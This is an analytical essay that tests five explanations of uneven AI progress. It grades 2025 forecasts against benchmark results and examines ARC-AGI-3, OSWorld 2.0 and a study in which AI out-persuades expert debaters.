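A proponent can answer that OpenAI was paying for work in all 44 occupations, since it recruited experts from each to write the test and quoted the results at launch. That is plausible, but if so, no occupation in GDPval can serve as a comparison.

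Someone could still carry out the original test with the public tasks. Percentage points are a poor measure here, because an occupation that starts at 50% has less room to rise than one that starts at 30%. It is better to compare odds, where $w$ is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{w_{2026}/(1-w_{2026})}{w_{2025}/(1-w_{2025})}$$

The overall gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was about 8.9-fold in odds, enough to take an occupation from 30% to 79%, or from 50% to 90%. If Mercury worked, financial analysts should show a clearly larger gain.

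The comparison occupations should also resemble financial analysts in task length and file type, because model performance varied with both. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45% on Excel files and 14% on plain text. Purchasing agents, who also work with spreadsheets, would be a better comparison than concierges.

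The result would have counted against the commercial-effort explanation if win rates had risen no more on analysts' tasks than on purchasing agents' tasks of the same length. But with only five public tasks per occupation, random error in a single win rate could be as large as 22 points, so only a very large effect would be detectable. OpenAI has 30 tasks per occupation, so it could publish a more useful answer.

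### Whether effort follows capability

Even a clear gain on financial analysts' tasks would not show that commercial effort caused it, because companies like to invest where progress looks easy. If OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-5 was starting to handle spreadsheets, they might have hired bankers for that reason, and the skill would have improved without them. In that case, effort could still help a forecaster predict progress, but it would not explain why AI is good at some things and bad at others.

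An OpenAI experiment gives the most direct evidence that effort can cause skill. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company gave an internal version of GPT-5 additional training to see whether its GDPval results would improve, and they did. In this case, the decision to train came before the gain. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the improvement or whether some occupations gained more than others.

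Less expensive effort also improved results. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files and used software to pick the best of four attempts. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the instructions raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Spending reports would not have recorded this work, which is a weakness of the proposed signals.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came only from later training. If so, that training raised OpenAI's GDPval score from 12.5% with GPT-4o to 39.0% with GPT-5. But this is an analyst firm's claim about effort in general, and it doesn't show that OpenAI got better at the particular jobs it paid for.

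Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic could show whether commercial effort causes improvement or results from it, because both companies face the same tasks. If spreadsheets are simply becoming easy for AI, both companies' models should improve on them together. If paying bankers helps, OpenAI's models should gain on Anthropic's in financial modeling but not in other work. The documented baseline is that Claude Opus 4.1 was better than GPT-5 at spreadsheets in 2025. The comparison would fail if Anthropic had a similar, unreported project.

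An experiment with random assignment would avoid that problem. A university group could list 40 tasks that have automatic checks and that AI companies seem to have neglected, choose 20 at random, and spend the same amount on training an openly available model for each. Comparing the average gain on those 20 with the average gain on the other 20 would measure the effect of effort. The variation in gains among the chosen 20 would be even more informative, because equal spending should produce roughly equal gains if effort were the whole explanation. Large differences would have to come from other factors, such as how reliable the checks were or how much text the model had already seen.

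### The score

| Claim | Task | Measure | Date | Threshold | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general claim: AI is good at what companies have paid to make it good at | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Karpathy, April 2026: an outside firm can train a model to work "pretty well" on a verifiable task that the big companies neglect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Narayanan doesn't appear in the table because he declines to forecast. The general claim scores zero for risk because no result can contradict it as long as people infer effort from results. Karpathy's prediction scores one point because it could turn out to be false.

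*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on the economic value of AI per unit of energy, introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval leaves out, such as environmental scientists and purchasing managers. OpenAI has been quoting GDPval results at launches, so it has had more reason to train for GDPval's occupations than for these. A proponent could make the much sharper prediction that the first flagship model OpenAI releases after March 2027 will match or beat experts at least 10 percentage points more often on GDPval's public tasks than on GDPWorks tasks of similar length.

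That claim would get 9 points, losing one for risk because many people would expect some gap. The condition about length is necessary because the median GDPWorks task takes an expert 4 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval, and the task-horizon explanation would predict a gap for that reason alone. If the model scored about 85% on both sets, random error in the difference would be around 5 percentage points with all the tasks, and more after matching them by length. A gap of zero would count against the commercial-effort explanation, and its proponents could not attribute it to unreported spending, because they would have named the signal in advance.

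## Scoring forecasts made for 2025 against the results

Most of the predictions above can't be checked until 2027 or later, but forecasts for 2025 already can be. Three sets are specific enough to grade: a list by Ege Erdil, a survey of 421 people, and the scenario *AI 2027*. None was made to test any of the five explanations, so a scorer has to grade the forecasts first and then decide which explanation, if any, the results support.

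### Erdil's list

Epoch AI published Erdil's list about ten months before the end of 2025. His main argument was about computing power. Nearly every leading model had used about as much training computation as GPT-4 or less, and he expected the next generation to use about ten times as much. He also assumed that better methods had doubled training efficiency every five months. A tenfold increase equals 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at that rate. Adding the ten months left in 2025 gave 27 months' worth of progress by December, more than the field had made since GPT-4.

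He expected this progress to be uneven. Models would more or less "solve" tasks they already had some competence at, such as programming, mathematics and short fiction. They would improve more slowly at agency, meaning planning and acting over many steps, and at staying coherent over long stretches of work. Models had improved little at either in two years, and his argument from evolution also implied that both would be hard for AI.

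Two of his forecasts concern benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 problems in real Python projects by editing the code, and automatic tests check each fix. According to Epoch AI's early 2026 review of the AI Digest survey, the best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 40.7% on FrontierMath.

Models passed both of Erdil's thresholds within six months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and a commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* quotes its SWE-bench Verified score as 93.9%. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's figures for the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a score of 87% on FrontierMath for Claude Fable 5 in June.

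Evidence on the other lines is thinner. In September 2025 OpenAI said its models had solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best student team solved 11. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math* describes cases where GPT-5 helped researchers in mathematics and other sciences. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue, the latest month's revenue times twelve, at about $20 billion.

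| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result on December 31, 2025 | Source of the result | Grade | When AI passed a missed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Epoch AI | Miss | April 2026, on Anthropic's figure |
| 75% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | Epoch AI | Miss | By June 2026, on a corrected version |
| Superhuman competitive programming | 12 of 12 problems, against 11 for the best student team | OpenAI | Hit, on one contest | |
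| OpenAI revenue of about $12 billion, with $4.5 billion in the last quarter | Annualized revenue of about $20 billion | AI Futures Project | Probable hit | |
| AI helps with mathematical research but does no original research | Published cases of help | OpenAI | Probable hit | |
| Agents reliably book a restaurant online, chart the best chess engine's rating since 2015, and list small companies that hold over $10 million in cash | No known trial | None | Unresolved | |
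| Agents cannot finish most new single-player video games | No known success | None | Probable hit | |
| Agents cannot repair a virtual machine's internet connection or change the music in a video | No known trial | None | Unresolved | |
| AI cannot write a compiler from scratch for a language about as complex as Rust | No known success | None | Probable hit | |
| AI cannot develop an original video game that sells over $100,000 on Steam | No known success | None | Probable hit | |
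| Most of AI's economic value comes from mundane skills | No public breakdown | None | Unresolved | |

Erdil missed the two predictions that could be checked against a public scoreboard, and he was too optimistic on both. Three of the five probable hits were predictions that AI would not do something within ten months, and the only evidence for them is that nobody has reported a success. In February 2026, Anthropic said that a team of Claude agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, and that it could build the core of the Linux operating system. C is a much smaller language than Rust, so Erdil's prediction about Rust still holds, but AI was probably closer to breaking it than he thought.

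Erdil forecast total revenue for the year, but the reported result is annualized, so the two can't be compared directly. An annualized $20 billion means about $1.7 billion in December. Erdil's $4.5 billion for the last quarter averages $1.5 billion a month, which is consistent with the reported result if revenue was still rising through the quarter. But he noted that his figure matched OpenAI's own forecast, which makes its accuracy less impressive.

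The restaurant, chess and company tasks would get 7 points on the five-point test, because he named them precisely and gave a date. They remain unresolved, apparently because nobody ran them. AI Futures Project judges that the agents of 2025 were impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice, which suggests that doing the tasks "reliably" would have been the hard part. Someone could still resolve them by giving each task 20 times to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on December 11, 2025, while the model remains available.

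An agent can get around the music task by replacing a video's soundtrack with one typed command, but Erdil specified standard video-editing software. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay on the future of AI, judges claims as a careful reader would have understood them at the time, not by their most defensible reading in hindsight. Under that rule, the typed command should not count against Erdil, because his heading was "Agents" and he was describing software that operates a computer as a person does.

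His forecast about mundane skills would get about 4 points, and settling it would require a breakdown of revenue by skill. Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September 2025, less than 2% of the combined $30.4 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had reached by December. But programmers also pay for AI in other ways, and a programming agent uses both kinds of skill, since it has to know the language and keep a plan going for hours.

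### Finding the right baseline

Erdil's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 9 points too high. OpenAI had reported 72% for its o3 model in December 2024, and a forecast of no change from that score would have been 9 points too low, so Erdil's skill is $1 - 9/9 = 0$. The survey's median forecast of 88% has a skill of $1 - 7/9 = 0.22$. *AI 2027* forecast 85% for mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, so its skill is $1 - 10.5/2.5 = -3.2$.

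However, 72% is the wrong baseline because, as *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains, o3's score counted the best of five attempts at each problem. Programmers fixing real bugs usually cannot see the tests that will judge their work, so they would not know which of five attempts to keep. The survey therefore accepted only single-attempt scores. The best of these rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024 and had reached 70% by early May 2025.

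| Forecast | Forecast score | Actual score | Skill against 72% | Best single-attempt score when published | Corrected skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median, December 2024 to January 2025 | 88% | 81% | 0.22 | 55–62% | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Erdil, early 2025 | 90% | 81% | 0 | 62–70% | 0.18 to 0.53 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | −3.2 | About 70% | About −1.3 |

Erdil's skill has a wide range because the record rose from 62% to 70% at about the time he published. The correction raises his skill from zero to a modest positive value but doesn't change the order of the three forecasts. *AI 2027* still does worse than a forecast of no change, partly because it looked only a few months ahead and scores move little in that time.

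The usual baseline, a continued trend, doesn't work here because the record rose by 7 points in December 2024 alone, and a straight line at that rate would have passed 100% in June 2025.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, collected forecasts between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress.

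The survey had five questions about benchmarks, four about the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, one about company revenue and one about public concern. The table shows the seven with numerical answers. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the intervals should contain the actual result.

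| Question | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Skill against no change | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (expert reference score = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 | 87% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
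| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 | 73% |

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was right because two errors happened to cancel. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the record rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterward.

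Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The starting figure they saw was partly out of date, but Epoch AI thinks this explains only some of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Erdil, writing a little later, implied annualized revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI alone, more than the survey's median for all three companies.

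The danger levels came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates how much a model could help with harms such as cyberattacks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The review counts all three as having risen. The average Brier score is then

$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.7^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

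which is slightly worse than the 0.25 baseline. But OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the weapons question would have to resolve as ambiguous. Without that question the average falls to 0.14, which is clearly better than guessing. The respondents' record on these questions therefore depends on whether a scorer maps an old category onto a new one.

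### How AI 2027 did

AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, graded its own scenario in early 2026. It expressed most numerical results as a pace, where 1 means events kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario was published in April 2025 and had the leading company reach a $500 billion valuation in June, which OpenAI did by October. That took about six months instead of the predicted two, so by simple division the pace was about a third.

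Overall, the project puts progress at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. It gets that figure by averaging within categories, such as revenue and computing power, and then across them. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which stayed mostly on schedule. The project prefers the lower figure because it considers computing power less informative about timelines than what AI can do. This is reasonable, but the project chose how to average after it had the results.

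OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly beat the scenario's $18 billion. The clearest failure was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario expected the score to rise 13 points by mid-2025 and it rose only 2.5. The project considers most of its qualitative predictions on pace, including computer-using agents that few people adopted and coding agents that behave more like employees. It concedes that it overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals, which it had predicted would be three to nine months and now estimates at zero to two.

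The score for the forecast of METR's time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the project's original graph, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the underlying model. If the forecast is judged by what a careful reader would have understood, the score is 0.66, because the graph was what people saw. The 1.04 is still useful for judging whether to trust the model.

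These mistakes are easy to forgive because the project published them. It also kept a public spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its grade.

### Choices that change a grade

FrontierMath scores depend on which version of the benchmark is used. Epoch AI released a second version on June 12, 2026, after an audit. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed 5. Across the whole benchmark, 42% of problems had needed attention. Scores rose across the board, but model rankings barely changed.

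On the corrected version, GPT-5.2 appears to score 67% on the main set, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. That makes Erdil's 75% 8 points too high and the survey's 40% 27 points too low, so Erdil's forecast was closer, whereas the survey's was closer on the original version. The forecasts should still be graded on the original version, because it was the only one that existed when people made them and the o3 score that guided them came from it. But the corrected scores are better evidence of how well Erdil judged the models' mathematical ability.

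The choice between a developer's figure and an independent run matters just as much. Epoch AI's runs on SWE-bench Verified give 74% for GPT-5.2 and 77% for an Anthropic model released in November 2025, compared with the 80.9% the survey used. By Anthropic's figures, AI passed Erdil's 90% in April 2026, but the highest score in any of Epoch AI's runs is 83%.

The maximum possible score on SWE-bench Verified is uncertain. Epoch AI's review cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems have errors, which would put the practical maximum between 90% and 95%. Erdil's median forecast of 90% would then be close to that maximum. The commenter who quoted the 93.9% had not been sure that such a score was possible. If 10% of the problems do have errors, Claude Mythos Preview must have passed some of them to score 93.9%, which might happen if it had seen the accepted fixes in training.

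A developer's access to the questions is another reason to prefer independent runs, though the one available comparison is reassuring. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI tested, while Epoch AI kept 20 private. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, the model should have solved a larger share of those.

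OSWorld keeps changing, which makes forecasts about it harder to grade. A major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of its tasks depend on live web pages. After publishing its review, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which lowered the survey's skill on that question from 0.85 to 0.74.

Some forecasts are hard to score because people disagree about what to measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. His words would be true of a company where AI types most of the lines and people make most of the decisions, though his listeners may not have taken him to mean that. Gary Marcus's forecast was much easier to grade because he and another forecaster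 had agreed on a list of tasks. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them, and the same collection marks him correct.

A forecast's error can be measured in points or as a delay, and Erdil's errors on two benchmarks are much closer in size when measured as delays. He was 9 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 34 points too high on FrontierMath. The best SWE-bench Verified score passed 90% about three months after his deadline, by Anthropic's figure, and the best score on the corrected version of FrontierMath passed 75% at most five and a half months after it. His forecast had allowed ten months, so progress was about 77% as fast as he forecast on SWE-bench Verified and at least 65% as fast on FrontierMath.

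Delay is more useful for deciding when to prepare, because scores can jump 20 points in a few months and then stop near the maximum. But for anyone who had to act by the deadline, such as a company that budgeted in January 2026 for an AI that could do 75% of such problems, level is the better measure.

Several of these tests can no longer distinguish strong models from one another. Epoch AI's table lists top scores of 100% on the corrected Tier 4 and 97% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic reports scores close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified. A forecast for 2027 therefore needs a test that the best models still often fail, or a time-horizon measure with tasks long enough for the measured horizon to keep rising.

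### Which explanation gets the credit

Erdil gave three reasons for his list: what models could already do, how much computing power companies would add, and how long a skill had been evolving. None of these is one of the five explanations. He relied most on existing competence, which is close to a trend. It implies that AI will keep improving where it is already improving, which a person with no view about causes could also have predicted.

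Elsewhere Erdil combined evolution with data abundance, but the list itself barely uses data. It comes closest in his expectation that AI would struggle where success requires deep familiarity with a narrow literature, as in much mathematical research, but he gave no test for that. A good grade for Erdil on programming and his poor grade on FrontierMath are therefore both weak evidence about the data abundance explanation.

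Erdil's argument relied on a tenfold increase in computing power, which may not have happened in 2025. AI Futures Project estimates, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company trained a substantially larger model that year than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February. It also thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably share one base model. If so, OpenAI's best products improved during 2025 without the tenfold increase, and Erdil's correct forecasts about programming came true for some other reason. The missing computing power could also explain his wrong forecasts, but they should still count as misses because he didn't make them conditional on the increase.

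The evolutionary argument did no better on OSWorld. Erdil expected agents to remain unimpressive at the end of 2025, but the best score on this test of computer use tripled to 72.6%, about the same as computer science students' 72.4%. The tasks take people only about two minutes, and an agent can do many of them with typed commands instead of a mouse, so the test barely measures planning over hours, the skill Erdil was most worried about.

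Erdil gave a better example in a conversation with Barnett that Epoch AI recorded about the same time. He described Claude taking about 72 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, an early cave in a Pokémon game. There are many instructions for the game online, and Claude could probably have told a stuck player what to do, but it could not follow the advice itself. This counts against the data-abundance explanation, unless the relevant data includes only recordings of people playing and not written instructions.

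In the same conversation Erdil said he had been too pessimistic about mathematics in November 2023, when he thought AI might take twice as long to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as then seemed likely. He had also been too cautious about revenue. His 2025 forecast for FrontierMath, by contrast, was too optimistic. People often overcorrect after a surprise, as the survey respondents did after o3. Epoch AI's reviewer admits to the same mistake, having expected in May 2025 that the FrontierMath record would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

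The verifiability explanation has one more direct test from 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. According to these arguments, companies would greatly expand reinforcement learning, and the 50% horizon on METR's tasks might reach eight hours by about the time GPT-5 came out in August. Companies did expand reinforcement learning on a large scale, but the horizon did not reach eight hours by then. METR's main estimate first exceeds eight hours for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, so the forecast was about half a year too early. Because Redwood Research called the forecast plausible and not likely, the miss is only weak evidence against the explanation.

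Survey respondents also reasoned from commercial effort, and they did badly. Some expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because companies quote it in their announcements and employ people to raise their scores on it. Others expected slow reported gains on Cybench because a high score would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks, which companies would rather not advertise. SWE-bench Verified finished 7 points below its median forecast, and Cybench finished 20 points above its own.

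This counts only slightly against the commercial-effort explanation. Companies might train hard for a skill they are reluctant to advertise, and security contests draw on programming ability the companies were already paying for. Scores on SWE-bench Verified also had little room left to rise, whereas scores on Cybench started at 35%. A fairer test would have compared two programming benchmarks with the same starting score, one that companies quote at launches and one they ignore.

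The compiler is the item on Erdil's list that best separates the explanations. Anyone can check a compiler by running programs through it, and the internet has plenty of compiler code and textbooks, so verifiability and data abundance both suggest early success. Erdil expected failure because such projects are long and models lose track of them, which is the task-horizon explanation. His forecast held through December 2025, but a published, serious attempt that failed would have been stronger evidence, since the absence of a compiler may only mean that nobody had yet paid for one.

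## Results on which the five explanations disagree

Erdil's compiler forecast was worth making because the five explanations disagreed about it. They rarely disagree about programming. All five are consistent with AI's success there, and a short calculation shows that this success does little to settle which explanation is right.

Suppose that at the start of 2025 proponents of each explanation had estimated the probability of a sharp improvement in AI programming. Those who favor verifiability or commercial effort might have said 0.95, those who favor data abundance 0.9, and those who favor tacit knowledge or task horizon 0.85. When the improvement came, the largest likelihood ratio between any two explanations would have been 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. Someone who had thought those two equally likely would then have given the better predictor a probability of 53%. Ten independent results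 of this kind would raise the odds only to about 3 to 1, and successive coding benchmarks are far from independent.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the ARC-AGI-3 games, attributes AI's success at coding to three causes. It argues that models can automate a field if their training covers it well and the field gives exact feedback on what is correct. Creating both conditions costs money, so companies start where they expect a return. This history is believable, but coding can't show how much each cause contributed because all three are present. Separating them requires a task in which some are present and others are missing.

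### Rating the task before looking at the score

After finding such a task, a scorer rates it on all five factors, using only documents that predate the result. Before looking at the result, the scorer also writes down what counts as doing well and whether each explanation implies that AI will do well or badly. For ARC-AGI-3, a suitable document is the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which came out two months before the first scores. In it, the ARC Prize promised hundreds of "never-before-seen" interactive environments, which is enough to rate the task low on data.

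The table applies this to ARC-AGI-3, OSWorld 2.0 (a test of long office jobs on a computer), and changing a stranger's political opinion in a text chat. "Well" means close to or better than the people in the comparison.

| Explanation | ARC-AGI-3 games | OSWorld 2.0 office jobs | Persuasion by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Well: the game detects a win | Well: software checks the end state | Badly: there is no right answer |
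| Data abundance | Badly: the games are new | Badly: companies rarely publish such work | Well: the internet is full of political argument |
| Tacit knowledge | Unclear | Badly: the instructions leave much unstated | Badly: few people can say how they persuade |
| Task horizon | Well: most games take minutes | Badly: the median job takes 1.6 hours | Well: a chat takes about 14 minutes |
| Commercial effort | Badly: nobody pays for this skill | Well: companies buy practice versions of office software | Badly: the reported spending went elsewhere |
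| Result | 0.5% in March 2026, 62.7% in September | 20.6% of jobs fully completed in June 2026 | AI 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters |

These ratings came after the results, so they illustrate the procedure but don't meet its standard. A rater in January 2026 might have marked ARC-AGI-3 as commercially valuable, because AI companies like to quote famous tests, or persuasion as checkable, because a survey can measure it.

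### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a few controls but no instructions, so it must work out both the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed it without having seen it before. The designers also judged two games too similar if one program could solve both with half the code of two separate solutions.

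The score depends on efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, then

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 actions where a good human player takes 10 therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the deliberately easy first level of a five-level game has one fifteenth of the weight. A model that matched people only on that level in every such game would average 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

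That score counts against the task-horizon explanation. METR had just estimated the same model's horizon at 12 hours for software tasks, while most of these games take people a few minutes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, and a test that leading models passed on the first day would have attracted little attention.

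By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet gave 66% in a post, but the published table has the lower figure. In the setup that preserves its reasoning between requests, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even in games it could solve. It now says this was wrong for the leading models.

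The September score counts against data abundance, since the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. A defender can reply that a company could generate the missing data by having a model write and solve similar games, training it on the solutions that a checker accepts, and repeating the process. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's own paper, argues that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' code for turning numbers into colors in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. As with synthetic Quechua, this method depends on a reliable checker, so its success would be evidence for verifiability instead.

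The commercial-effort explanation also implied a low score in September, unless its proponents add after the fact that companies began to care once the test was famous. OpenAI did use the result in its publicity, and drew a conclusion about artificial general intelligence that ARC Prize declined to endorse.

Verifiability fits the two scores together best, because it implies poor results before anyone can practice and fast gains afterwards. Outsiders can't confirm that practice caused the gains unless OpenAI discloses whether Astra trained on similar games. If it didn't, the jump came from general ability, which verifiability doesn't predict. The paper's own rule, that models need both coverage of a field and exact feedback, did worse. ARC-AGI-3 offered feedback without coverage, and in April the foundation still considered highly efficient adaptation "well outside our reach".

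### Long jobs on a computer

One job in OSWorld 2.0 is to file an expense claim. The agent has to follow a guideline, work through an outdated web portal, match receipts in an email account to bank charges and find employee details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change the claim. If the documents contradict each other, the agent is supposed to ask the user.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 such jobs. Software checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per job. A language model judges the few things software cannot, which make up about 12% of the score. The strict score counts only jobs that pass every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed.

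The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. The jobs it failed to finish therefore earned about 43% of the credit on average, so a typical failure was more than one slip near the end. On the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes, leading agents score 79–83%.

Task length predicts part of this well. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the jobs that take people under 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of the jobs that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished a longer one. But the low success rate on the shortest jobs is a problem for the task-horizon explanation. If a half-hour job has a 22% chance of success and the rate falls with length as in METR's formula, with the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example, the 50% horizon is about 7 minutes, a hundredth of the horizon METR measured on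 software. The estimate is rough, since the test has few jobs that short and its scoring is strict, but no plausible correction would close a hundredfold gap.

The data-abundance explanation also implied poor results. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that companies seldom share complete workflows, because they contain private data or depend on in-house tools. The support is weak, because the original OSWorld tasks were both shorter and better documented, and comparing the two tests can't separate the effects of length and documentation.

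Tacit knowledge explains only part of this result. It seems to fit because agents did worst when they had to recover information that the instructions omit, keep track of many items or reconcile conflicting records. But most of the omitted information is written down somewhere on the computer, whereas tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can't state. In the expense job, for example, the employee number is in an old report, where a person who had never worked at the company could find it.

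The result counts against the commercial-effort explanation, which implied progress. By the paper's estimate of economic value, the largest shares of these jobs are document preparation, software and databases, and financial and operations analysis, all of which companies want to automate. Proponents can say that the investment has not had time to produce results, but that would also excuse a flat score on the financial tasks that OpenAI paid former bankers to model. The argument is useful only if they say when progress should appear.

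The verifiability explanation's score depends largely on whose version a scorer uses. Wei asks for a check that takes seconds, which this test has. Karpathy also asks for efficient practice, and practice here is slow. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per job, so one computer running nonstop would return 36 results a day, compared with 43,200 for a two-second programming test. Wei's version therefore did worse than Karpathy's, though Wei's deadline is still years away.

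Scores have risen since June, but it is hard to say by how much. Steel.dev, which tracks reported results, lists strict scores of 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, reported by Meta, and 31.4% for Claude Opus 5, from a test run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. An Anthropic table reproduced by Vellum gives Opus 5 39.6%. Anthropic's launch figures include 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but that run used modified tasks and grading. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on a subset of jobs that need no internet connection, so it does not measure how many jobs Astra finishes. A revised set of tasks came out in August, but Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) found in early September that the official leaderboard had not changed since June 25.

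The strict scores closest to the original conditions suggest a gain of about 11 points in a few months. Even on the most generous figures, AI fails to finish most of the jobs, so it still counts as doing "badly" for all five explanations.

### Persuading strangers

Persuasion was one of David Autor's examples of work whose rules people can't state. The best test of that idea so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities released the preprint in June 2026 and later extended it. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations.

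In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for it, then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

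| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among such workers | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers (a later experiment) | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Coaching raised the number of checkable claims they made by 54%, but the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, about 50 words after a minute and a half. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly.

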